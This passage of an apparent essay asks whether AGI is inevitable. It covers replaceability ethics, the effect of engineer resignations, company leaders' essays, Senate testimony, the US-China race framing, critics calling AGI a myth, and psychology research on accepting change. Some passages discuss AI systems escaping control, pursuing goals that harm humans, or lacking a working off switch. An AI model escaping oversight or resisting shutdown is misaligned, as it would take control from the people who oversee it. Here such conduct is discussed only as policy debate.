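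A government wouldn't need all this at the start. If it could secure its power for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

To last indefinitely, the government has to keep reducing its risk of losing power. If the risk stays at 10% in each successive period, its chance of still being in power after ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years, is 0.9^10, or about 35%. It could therefore rule for many generations, but its chance of surviving would keep falling towards zero. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that it never loses power is about 81%.

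MacAskill considers the objection that history has been in constant flux and that the effects of our actions eventually disappear. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably, but still settles in one slot. The analogy shows only that flux can end. Whether it will end depends on technology that nobody has, above all an AGI that reliably keeps the goal it was given, and current alignment methods are far from achieving that. MacAskill is also uncertain, and expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century.

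If MacAskill is even partly right, the certainty of AGI would make present decisions more important, because early decisions would do more to shape what follows. But it would not give the public a say in those decisions, and a government that can make its choices permanent has less reason to consult anyone.

### The officer who doubted the alarm

Some critics of determinism argue that influence follows a power law, so that a few people at a few moments decide far more than everyone else. Their favourite example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty on 26 September 1983 when an early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. He correctly judged it a false alarm. If a more obedient officer had been on duty, the critics say, there might have been a nuclear war. If one person's judgement can change the course of history, they conclude, then small differences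 add up and that course can't be fixed.

Other determinists reply that this overrates individual will. They think the need to produce things drives history, and individuals affect only how long each step takes and who benefits. Both sides cite printing. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it changed Europe more, because casting a few dozen letters is much easier than casting thousands of characters. The critics say this shows that one invention can have quite different results in different places. The determinists point out that computers now set Chinese text as easily as English, so the results eventually converged. Both are right, but this took some five hundred years, and people in between lived their whole lives with the different results.

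Petrov is a strong example of someone whose actions mattered, but it is less clear that he saved the world, because the decision to launch belonged to his superiors, who might also have doubted the alarm. He is also a poor model for most people who work on AI. Petrov could stop the warning alone because it had to pass through him, whereas AGI needs only one builder, so one person's refusal doesn't prevent it. The nearest equivalent to Petrov in an AI company is someone who has to approve a model before its release. And if influence does follow a power law, most citizens have very little of it.

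### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

An engineer who accepts all this may conclude that she does nothing wrong by helping to build AGI, since others would build it without her. Drago calls this attitude "technocalvinism" because it treats technology as predestined and the builder as blameless. Drago also compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". *Water Above the Ocean* tells people who speed AI up not to pose as "innocent agents of gravity". Both complaints are fair, but neither explains what is wrong with the excuse when someone else really would do the work.

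The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined whether a person's action matters if someone else would do the same thing anyway in a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because another scientist would otherwise accept it. Glover was sympathetic to consequentialism, the view that only an action's results make it right or wrong, so he could not condemn the job without considering its results. He first distinguished "my action makes very little difference" from "my action makes no difference at all".

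Glover answers the first with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are having lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has done no harm, but the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover infers that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for students, notes that each bandit's share still equals one villager's lunch.

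Progress in AI research often comes from many small contributions. If 1,000 engineers together bring AGI forward by three years, each brings it forward by about a day on average, and that day affects everyone in the world. This average is less useful if the danger lies in crossing a threshold, such as building the first system that escapes control, because a single contribution would then determine whether the threshold is crossed and most others would make no difference.

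"Someone else will do it" belongs to the second kind, and Glover thinks it is sometimes true but usually incomplete. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do something more useful instead, while the person who takes it might not have done so. Colleagues may think less of such work if someone they respect refuses it on principle. A scientist who takes the job while disapproving of it may have to keep up a pretence for years, which is bad for anyone's honesty. Each refusal can also make the next more likely, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

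Glover admits that these side effects might favour taking the job for a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other offer. He is also suspicious of people who refuse only so that evil will not come about through them, because others may suffer as a result.

Many moral theories don't excuse a harmful act just because the harm would have happened anyway. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) points out that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. This seems right, and it means blame doesn't depend only on whether an action changed the result. An engineer could be blameworthy for building something reckless even if AGI would have arrived on the same day without her.

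Governments use the excuse as well. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If Chinese officials reason the same way about Americans, each government's excuse depends on what the other does, and an agreement between them could remove both excuses. An engineer can't make such an agreement with every possible replacement, but the US government can negotiate with Beijing.

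### When being replaceable is a good reason

Replaceability does sometimes bear on what someone should do. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines an altruist who could become an engineer at a petrochemical company. The job is competitive, so if she turned it down, someone else would take it and pollute at least as much as she would. If she takes it and gives much of her salary to charity, nobody is worse off and some people are better off. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately mismanaged them, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. The argument does not extend to hitmen or concentration camp guards, whose careers MacAskill calls reprehensible.

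A criticism of this argument on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog estimates that the people who packaged mortgages into securities could not undo the harm they caused even by giving away everything they ever earned. This shows how badly MacAskill's point about one altruistic banker works for a whole profession, in which everyone can be replaced by someone using the same excuse. It doesn't refute his point about the single banker, who might still do better than the alternative.

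Employees of safety-minded AI companies make a case like Schindler's. They argue that many developers do not want to slow down and would be delighted if a careful competitor withdrew. Critics answer that the careful company speeds up the race by taking part. The employees' argument depends on whether the company really is more careful, and whether the benefit of that care outweighs the harm of the added speed.

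Few workers are perfectly replaceable. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, once encouraged people to think about replaceability and later apologised for presenting it too simply. When someone turns down a job, the employer sometimes can't fill it at the same salary. The second choice is usually worse at the job than the first, and whoever takes it leaves another post empty. AI companies have acted as if some researchers are hard to replace. Drago cites one who turned down a billion dollars from Meta and accepted only after the company reportedly added another half a billion. This may be changing. Axios reports that OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", and as AI does more of the research, most human researchers will become easier to replace.

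### What one resignation changes

Suppose ten engineers have 240 person-months of work left on a new model, so they will finish in 24 months. One of them resigns on principle. The company takes four months to find a replacement, who works at 80% of her speed.

In those four months the other nine engineers do 36 person-months of work. The remaining 204 go at a rate of 9.8 a month and take another 20.8 months. The model is therefore ready after 24.8 months, about 25 days late. If nobody had replaced her, it would have been 2.7 months late, so the company has cancelled about 70% of her effect but not all of it. (This assumes that the work divides evenly, which is rarely true of software, and that no rival finishes first.)

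By resigning, she may also have changed how safe the model is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous flaw, which she would have caught 60% of the time and her replacement will catch 40% of the time. Her resignation has then delayed the model by 25 days but raised the chance that the company releases it with the flaw from 4% to 6%. Unless somebody makes very good use of those days, she should probably have stayed. If her replacement were more careful than she was, resigning would have both delayed the model and made it safer.

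The delay is much longer if five of the ten resign together and the company can replace only two of them, again after four months and at 80% of the speed. The five who remain do 20 person-months of work in those four months, and the enlarged team does the other 220 at a rate of 6.6 a month. The model is then ready after about 37 months. That delay of more than a year is about 16 times as long as the delay from one resignation.

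## Who says AI cannot be steered, and what do lawmakers do with the claim?

An engineer who resigns delays a model by weeks, but a legislature can bind every company in its country. Legislators are unlikely to try if they think nobody can steer AI. Some company leaders have encouraged that belief, in essays addressed to all of humanity and in testimony to the US Senate, and some senators have talked in much the same way. This shared language is poor evidence that either group persuaded the other. The clearest signs of persuasion are for a narrower claim, that America can't slow down because China won't.

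Some people who reject the idea that AGI is inevitable call it a myth, while others consider it a real danger that humanity could still choose not to build.

### A future with an institution behind it

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared, institutionally backed picture of the future that a technology should bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea in 2009 by comparing how the United States and South Korea promoted nuclear power. An imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live, which a forecast does not. It also needs someone with authority to present it in public. When the head of a company building a machine promises that it will cure most diseases, the promise can attract money and staff, while the same promise from an anonymous blogger has little effect. Once enough people share the picture, they tend to forget that other futures were possible.

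Jasanoff and Kim first studied governments. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) applies their idea to OpenAI and Anthropic, which voters can't remove as they can a government. Barkett closely read two essays from the autumn of 2024 to find rhetorical moves that they share despite their different styles. Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about ten times longer.

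The most relevant of these is to present AGI as the next stage of human history. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path exists before anyone decides to walk it. Altman also sums up decades of rival research programmes and enormous investments in three words, "deep learning worked", which leaves out that people had to choose to bet on it.

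Barkett finds three other moves in both essays. First, each man rejects the role of prophet and then adopts it. Amodei, for instance, criticises AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then predicts that AI could double the human lifespan. Second, each mentions risks but quickly moves past them. Altman compares people who worry about losing their jobs to lamplighters, who would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Third, each describes a future that seems to need a company like his own, without discussing the company's revenue, investors or competitors.

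Barkett's reading fits Altman better than Amodei. The passage that Barkett treats as Amodei's direct statement of destiny is about democracy and the rule of law, not AGI. Amodei writes that humanity was heading toward them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and calls AI an "opportunity" to get there sooner. Even the path Altman describes depends on human will. Both men write in a tone of inevitability, but neither quite says that AGI will come whatever people do.

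Barkett concludes that the two companies' position pushes their leaders to write this way, since competitors would normally want to sound different. Two essays can't establish that, and a shared background could explain much of the similarity, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before leaving with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Barkett says imitation and market pressure may also contribute, and acknowledges that there is no comparable company whose leader wrote something different. The study also doesn't test whether readers believed either essay.

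Amodei has since provided something like the missing comparison. In a post on 4 June 2026, quoted in Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), Anthropic said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "is not inevitable", and that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced development. Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September and outlined laws for pacing AI in November, although he opposes a general pause. The 2024 essay therefore no longer gives his whole position. He still had the same job at the same company, so his job evidently doesn't dictate what he writes.

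Anthropic still makes one of the moves that Barkett describes. It promised that its own institute would help build the systems that a slowdown would require, which keeps the company in a central role. Some critics also doubt its motives. Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public only days before. Still, a leading developer had now said publicly that delay might be good.

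### Three manifestos

Other people besides company leaders also write as if the future were nearly settled. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three camps that disagree about almost everything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm that AI does now, especially to marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined the future each text describes, its view of society, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much people can still change.

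| Text | What happens by default | What the writers want | What they neglect or dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | A global "off switch" for its development | Anything between a halt and catastrophe |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Markets and technology bring abundance, unless regulators interfere | Faster building and free markets | Regulation and public oversight |
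| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* | AI deepens existing inequality | Research led by communities, which can refuse harmful systems | Reform through existing institutions |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in all three texts because each presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the writers' own solution. That definition is too broad. A forecaster who says a river will flood the town unless someone raises the banks is not a fatalist, and MIRI likewise describes a catastrophe because it wants governments to prevent one. In Brake's terms, MIRI's claim is weak inevitability. DAIR fits the determinist label even less well, since it insists that people can refuse to build a system at all.

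Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they say that each text narrows the choices. Someone who read only MIRI's would see just two options, a worldwide halt or disaster, and might never think about making developers pay for the damage they cause. Someone who read only Andreessen's might see any rule as an attack on progress. Still, a reader who sees two options has more choice than one who believes only one path is possible.

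They also look for determinism in government policy, with mixed results. They object to the EU's AI Act for sorting uses into risk categories in advance, and to President Biden's 2023 executive order for setting a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. Such rules may be too rigid, but they are attempts to control AI, and the Act bans some uses. A better example is a study they cite, by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they drew different conclusions about what to do. Governments seem able to call AI inevitable and still make choices about it.

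One text can't represent a whole camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they are offering a snapshot. They also say it is unclear whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel.

### The genie in the Senate

Companies speak directly to lawmakers at hearings. In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all 15 hours of testimony by marking short passages and grouping them into themes. Three beliefs kept coming up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead its development so that American values prevail.

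William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone could get the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Cory Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Altman described a choice between giving society time to adjust and building a very powerful system in secret before "dropping it on the world all at once". He did not call AI inevitable, but he also did not mention the option of not building such a system.

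The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the three witnesses at the subcommittee's second hearing, in July 2023, had signed an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers.

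Leach infers that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to conclude that no law would slow AI or meaningfully shape it. Blumenthal's words don't support the second part of that claim. He had given up on a pause but still wanted regulation. His complaint that the gold rush had no law enforcers suggests that he wanted some, and about six weeks later he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced models. Altman had also asked for a licensing agency at the first hearing.

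His forecast was correct, since no pause followed. But unlike a spectator, a senator who predicts what Congress will do is partly predicting his own vote and speeches. If enough senators withhold support for a pause because they expect it to fail, it will fail even if most of them want it.

Leach set out to trace the industry's influence on how senators understand AI, but the study shows only that senators and the industry talk about AI in the same terms. Senators sometimes spoke first. Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, in May 2023, before Dally did at the third, in September. Leach also writes that senators connected AI with American values after industry representatives had done so. Yet Senator Chris Coons raised his concern about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, before either of the witnesses Leach quotes on competition with China had testified. Booker and Coons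 may well have picked up these ideas from companies elsewhere, but the transcripts don't show whether they did.

The evidence of influence is somewhat better for the belief in AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Senator Dick Durbin marvelled that AI could turn a sketch of a website on a napkin into working code, which sounds much like a demonstration OpenAI had given two months earlier. These examples are consistent with influence, but hopes of curing cancer are common enough that Blumenthal didn't need to get the idea from Altman.

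Leach also says that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but the study's own list of 21 witnesses is more mixed. It lists eight simply as technology industry and another five with partial or former ties to it. Elsewhere, the paper counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants. Russell, an academic who wanted a pause, gave perhaps the most vivid picture of an irresistible force when he estimated the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

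To show influence, a researcher would need to know what senators believed before the companies spoke to them, or how bills changed after lobbyists visited. Comparing senators with a lot of industry contact to those with little would also help.

Leach notices a tension in how the companies described AI, as both unstoppable and fragile enough for a clumsy law to stall it. Both claims can be true if they mean that nobody can stop AI from being developed somewhere in the world, but a law could harm America's lead. In that case, the argument against regulation depends almost entirely on America having a rival.

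### How companies sold a race with China

For American companies, that rival has usually been China. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors if the law restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

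Later campaigns cited competition with China to oppose particular rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 comments to the Trump administration on a national AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, even one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. That August Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which has raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

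The companies' picture of China doesn't match China's published plans very well. Its main national AI strategy, AI+, aims to use AI across industry to boost the economy and cope with demographic change, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require. Published plans are not proof. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons while it was making them, and several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. Still, anyone who says that Beijing is racing towards superintelligence needs evidence beyond the assumption that it must be.

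Export controls are the strongest evidence that the story changed American policy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and full of industry insiders called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, later joined the White House science office, and the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. These events suggest influence much more strongly than anything in the hearings, but the officials responsible had their own reasons to distrust China.

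The case of SB 1047 is less clear. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents had wanted, but nobody has shown how much the warnings about China contributed. His main stated reason was that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky ways.

Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls behind. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. So invoking the race doesn't settle what the government should do, but it makes slowing down very hard to propose. When Bernie Sanders appeared alongside two Chinese scientists in the spring of 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

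Such talk could help start the race it describes by making each side expect the other to race. A participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the Trump administration's plan, which opens with a race for "global dominance", had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. Even so, the United States announced an official dialogue with China on AI in September 2026.

Much of the Transformer article is based on a forthcoming paper that its reporter co-wrote. The publication also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy towards China. The article criticises that policy too, so the funding doesn't seem to have shielded the think tanks' work from criticism.

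### Myth or danger?

Most of the critics discussed so far would agree that companies benefit when people think AGI is inevitable, but they disagree about whether AGI is real enough to be worth fighting over.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will solve everything, any present harm looks small, and nobody has to explain how the solution will work. For example, Eric Schmidt has dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate, arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. Governments can also use talk of AGI as an excuse to do nothing about the AI that people already live with.

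James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, calls this process the "manufacture of inevitability" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He notes that forecasters have been placing human-level AI a couple of decades away since the mid-twentieth century. The date is always near enough to attract investment while still postponing accountability. That investment helps the forecast come true, as with Moore's law. O'Sullivan thinks technology leaders mean "you can't stop us" when they say that nobody can stop progress.

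Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, goes further and calls AGI a myth. According to the project's summary of his 2024 paper, he identifies three fallacies: that a machine can have a general intelligence like ours, that it would have human-like goals such as self-preservation, and that superior calculation would give it unlimited control over resources and institutions. In the subtitle of his journal article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Others, including Hanna and Bender (2025) in *The Myth of AGI*, use similar language.

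Garrison Lovely also denies that AGI is inevitable, but believes it is possible and could kill everyone. In Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable*, he argues that technology comes from deliberate human choices and that people can shape the forces behind those choices. In Keep the Future Human's *The choice before us*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, similarly calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate". He says that stories of inevitability "leave us disempowered".

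If Mueller's first point is about what machines can do, the word "myth" fits the AI of late 2026 poorly. Claude, a general-purpose model that also writes code and answers everyday questions, has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025 the AI Now Institute dismissed FrontierMath as a test of narrow, closed-ended questions. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the benchmark's top tier, and the institute's objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open research problem.

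The AI Now Institute also cited a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That figure is too old to carry much weight now. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* reports that 77% in the same survey prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. This result is less dated because it is a view about what researchers should do, which better models don't refute.

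A machine can put people out of work or be dangerous even if "general intelligence" has no clear definition. Mueller can still say that the concept is muddled, since the definitions conflict and Astra does much worse on some tests than on others.

Mueller's second point, about human-like goals, is right. Evolution gave people a drive to survive, and there is no reason to assume that a machine would have the same one. But Lovely's argument doesn't depend on a machine having that drive. People have wiped out many species without hating them, as a by-product of wanting something else, and he compares humanity to an anthill in the way of a planned dam. A machine pursuing almost any large goal could do similar harm.

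The third point is the strongest. Controlling a country takes building permits, factories and cooperative officials, none of which are needed to prove a theorem. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone brings unlimited power. But a machine could do a great deal of damage without unlimited power, and people are already giving AI agents access to their accounts and equipment.

So "myth" is a fair description of an all-powerful machine, but no longer of AI that rivals experts across much of intellectual work. Anyone who defends the public's choice by arguing that AGI can't exist has a weaker case each time AI gains a new ability. Lovely and Aguirre avoid this problem because they claim that people can refuse AGI even if it would work.

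In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre proposes building "Tool AI" instead of AGI. Under his proposal, developers could make systems that are highly autonomous, general or capable, and with great care could combine two of these properties, but not all three. He argues that waiting does little harm compared with rushing, because humanity can build AGI later if it learns to do so safely. He accepts that cures for some diseases would come later, which he calls "a real cost". But the leading agents of late 2026 already have a good deal of all three. Depending on where they drew the line, governments might have to take away products that people already use, which is harder than forbidding something nobody has.

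Aguirre hoped that AI would help prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as an off switch that works. This looks more realistic than it did in 2025, because the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can now help produce very long checked proofs. But nobody yet knows how to write "this model will stay under control" as a statement that a computer could check, and that may be the harder part.

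### Do warnings about superintelligence help the companies?

The AI Now Institute argues that people who warn of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Their warnings make AI sound all-powerful, which attracts investors and encourages governments to race. O'Sullivan adds that the companies can then present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need more money and less regulation to protect everyone from what they are building.

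Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 about the dangers and power of AGI. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the essay's prediction that AGI will provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". Aschenbrenner concluded that America should build faster to beat China. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. A reader who believes such a warning could reasonably demand either a treaty or a crash programme to build AGI.

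But many people who give these warnings have asked for things that the companies did not want. Some signed the letter calling for a pause, and some supported SB 1047, which OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz opposed. Aguirre's website, Keep the Future Human, says that unchecked development will "almost inevitably" lead to the replacement of humans, but adds that "it doesn't have to". A warning like that opens a debate about whether to build AGI, unless the speaker goes on to say that a particular company must get there first.

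O'Sullivan's worry about attention is harder to dismiss. Algorithms already set the pace for warehouse workers, and politicians who spend a year on superintelligence have less time for those workers. But he and the people who worry about extinction could agree on some remedies. He wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, and he wants international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. Most people who worry about extinction would support both. He also wants citizens' assemblies with real authority over uses such as facial recognition, which can be set up without settling whether superintelligence is possible.

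Mueller is the exception, because he rejects both the danger and the remedy. He denies that AGI is inevitable, but he treats the failure of any pause as certain. The Internet Governance Project says a pause "just does not work" because every major government and company would have to take part, and each would gain by cheating. Nobody could force a large country to comply, it argues, and checking would require surveillance of computing around the world.

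His fear of surveillance is reasonable, since governments have often used national security to justify excessive control of technology. But the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles for years with no higher authority to punish either side. Each could watch the other's launchers by satellite and go back to building if it caught the other cheating. Whether a pause on AI could work the same way depends on whether inspectors can see enough of what happens inside a data centre without seeing everything else.

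## Do people who are told a technology is inevitable stop resisting it?

Critics of the AI companies fear that people who keep hearing that AGI is inevitable will stop resisting it. No one seems to have tested this directly, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In experiments, people often warm to an unwelcome change if they think it is certain, but may resist it harder if it is only very likely. In Canberra, residents who called drone deliveries a done deal campaigned against them anyway. Americans' opinions of AI became more negative between 2025 and 2026, even as more of them used it.

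Talk of inevitability could weaken resistance in two ways. People might come to like the technology, or they might keep disliking it but decide opposing it is pointless. Most of the relevant psychology research is about liking, so it offers little evidence on whether people give up.

### Liking what seems likely

In the week before the US presidential election of November 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University for *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Each person read one of five forecasts, ranging from a 51% to 43% win for Al Gore to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. The forecasts supposedly came from experts who had predicted the last four elections almost exactly. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

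Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate more highly when he seemed more likely to win, even if he was from the other party. The rise in Democrats' ratings of Bush was only marginally significant. People who belonged to neither party showed no such tendency, perhaps because they cared less who won.

The forecast mattered much less than party loyalty. The published statistics imply that party explained about 40% of the variation in the ratings and the forecast only 4 to 6%, if we set aside the variation that other factors explained. Democrats who expected Bush to win minded the prospect a little less, but they did not become Bush supporters.

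Kay and colleagues then told 203 Stanford undergraduates that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition fees. Students minded a very large increase less when it was more likely, and found a very large cut less attractive when it was less likely. The likelihood of a small change made no difference to their views of it. This experiment avoids a problem with the election survey, in which a forecast that Bush would win also implied that many others supported him. University officials set the fees, so the forecast gave no information about what other students wanted.

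Neither study measured whether anyone would vote, protest or campaign. A student could find a fee increase slightly less bad and still march against it.

### Certain, or only very likely

A small doubt about whether a change will happen may reverse the effect. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower city speed limits would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

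Students who thought the new limits were certain viewed them more favourably than students who had read nothing more, while those who thought the limits were only probable viewed them less favourably. The standardised effects were 0.26 and −0.18 respectively, where zero means no effect. They were 0.41 and −0.40 among students who drove often, while students who rarely drove showed neither reaction.

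Laurin and colleagues found the same pattern among 258 American adults who read about a ban on using a phone while driving. People who thought an American ban was certain said that being able to use a phone while driving mattered less to them. When officials still had even a "quite small" chance of rejecting the ban, people said that being able to do so mattered more. The likelihood of a ban in India had no significant effect on their attitudes, which suggests that they were not simply taking certainty as a sign that the ban was a good idea.

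If people react to AI in the same way, telling them that AGI is certain could have the opposite effect from telling them that it is 95% likely. But speakers can't easily control which of these their listeners believe. Kay and colleagues had a separate group of students read the tuition forecasts and rate how likely the change was on a 9-point scale. Students told that the chance was 20% gave an average rating of 4.3, and those told 80% gave only 6.0. Someone who hears a chief executive call AGI certain, and then hears critics deny it, may conclude that AGI is merely likely and resist it more.

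These two sets of findings are hard to reconcile. Kay and colleagues found that people liked an election result more as its chance rose from 20% to 80%, even though it was never certain, whereas Laurin and colleagues found that people resisted changes that were very likely but not certain. One possible explanation is that a speed limit or phone ban takes away something people are used to doing, which an election result doesn't. If so, people might accept the arrival of AGI but resist an employer who makes them use AI.

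The conflict could also be due to chance. The speed limit experiment had only about 25 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more (2.8 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.79), which psychologists consider large. Several of the important results were also close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

People may also resist a restriction less when they pay little attention to it. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were too mentally occupied to think about it. A company that wanted little resistance might therefore do better to introduce its AI quietly than to announce that nobody can stop it.

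### When the change takes effect

People may also warm to a change on the day it takes effect, even if they have expected it for months. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) examines three real events and reports more favourable attitudes just after each one than just before it. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes. Laurin surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles and 50 in the following week. She surveyed 127 Ontario smokers two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 others two days after it. The largest study followed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's first inauguration in January 2017.

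The smokers seem to have adjusted their memories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, they had all said in an earlier survey how often they smoked in the places the ban would cover. Those who were asked again before the ban gave the same figure, while those who were asked after it remembered smoking there less than they had first reported.

People could also warm to a change because it turns out better than they feared. Laurin's best evidence against this explanation comes from Trump's inauguration, after which Americans were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. The shift appeared even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and who disapproved of how he handled the inauguration. The bottle study is far too small to add much, and only one of the three studies was preregistered,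 meaning that Laurin committed to a plan before collecting the data.

If Laurin is right, AI companies would win more acceptance by putting products into use than by predicting that they will do so. But people don't always accept a result. PsyPost describes a study that randomly assigned 1,672 Americans to answer a survey either in the week after the 2020 election or in the following week, when they knew that Joe Biden had won. Republicans' faith in the election fell once the result was known. The study measured trust in the election, not liking for Biden, so it doesn't contradict Laurin, but it does show that people can respond to an unwelcome result by losing trust in the process that produced it.

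There seems to be no direct replication of the 2002 or 2012 experiments, and two related findings have failed to replicate. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification* records that a Japanese team failed in 2026 to replicate a 2005 study by Kay and others on how people justify their society. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a classic cognitive dissonance experiment that many laboratories together failed to reproduce. Kay and colleagues drew partly on dissonance theory. Neither experiment involved telling people how likely something was, so the failures are a reason for caution about the 2002 and 2012 findings but don't refute them.

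### Coffee by drone

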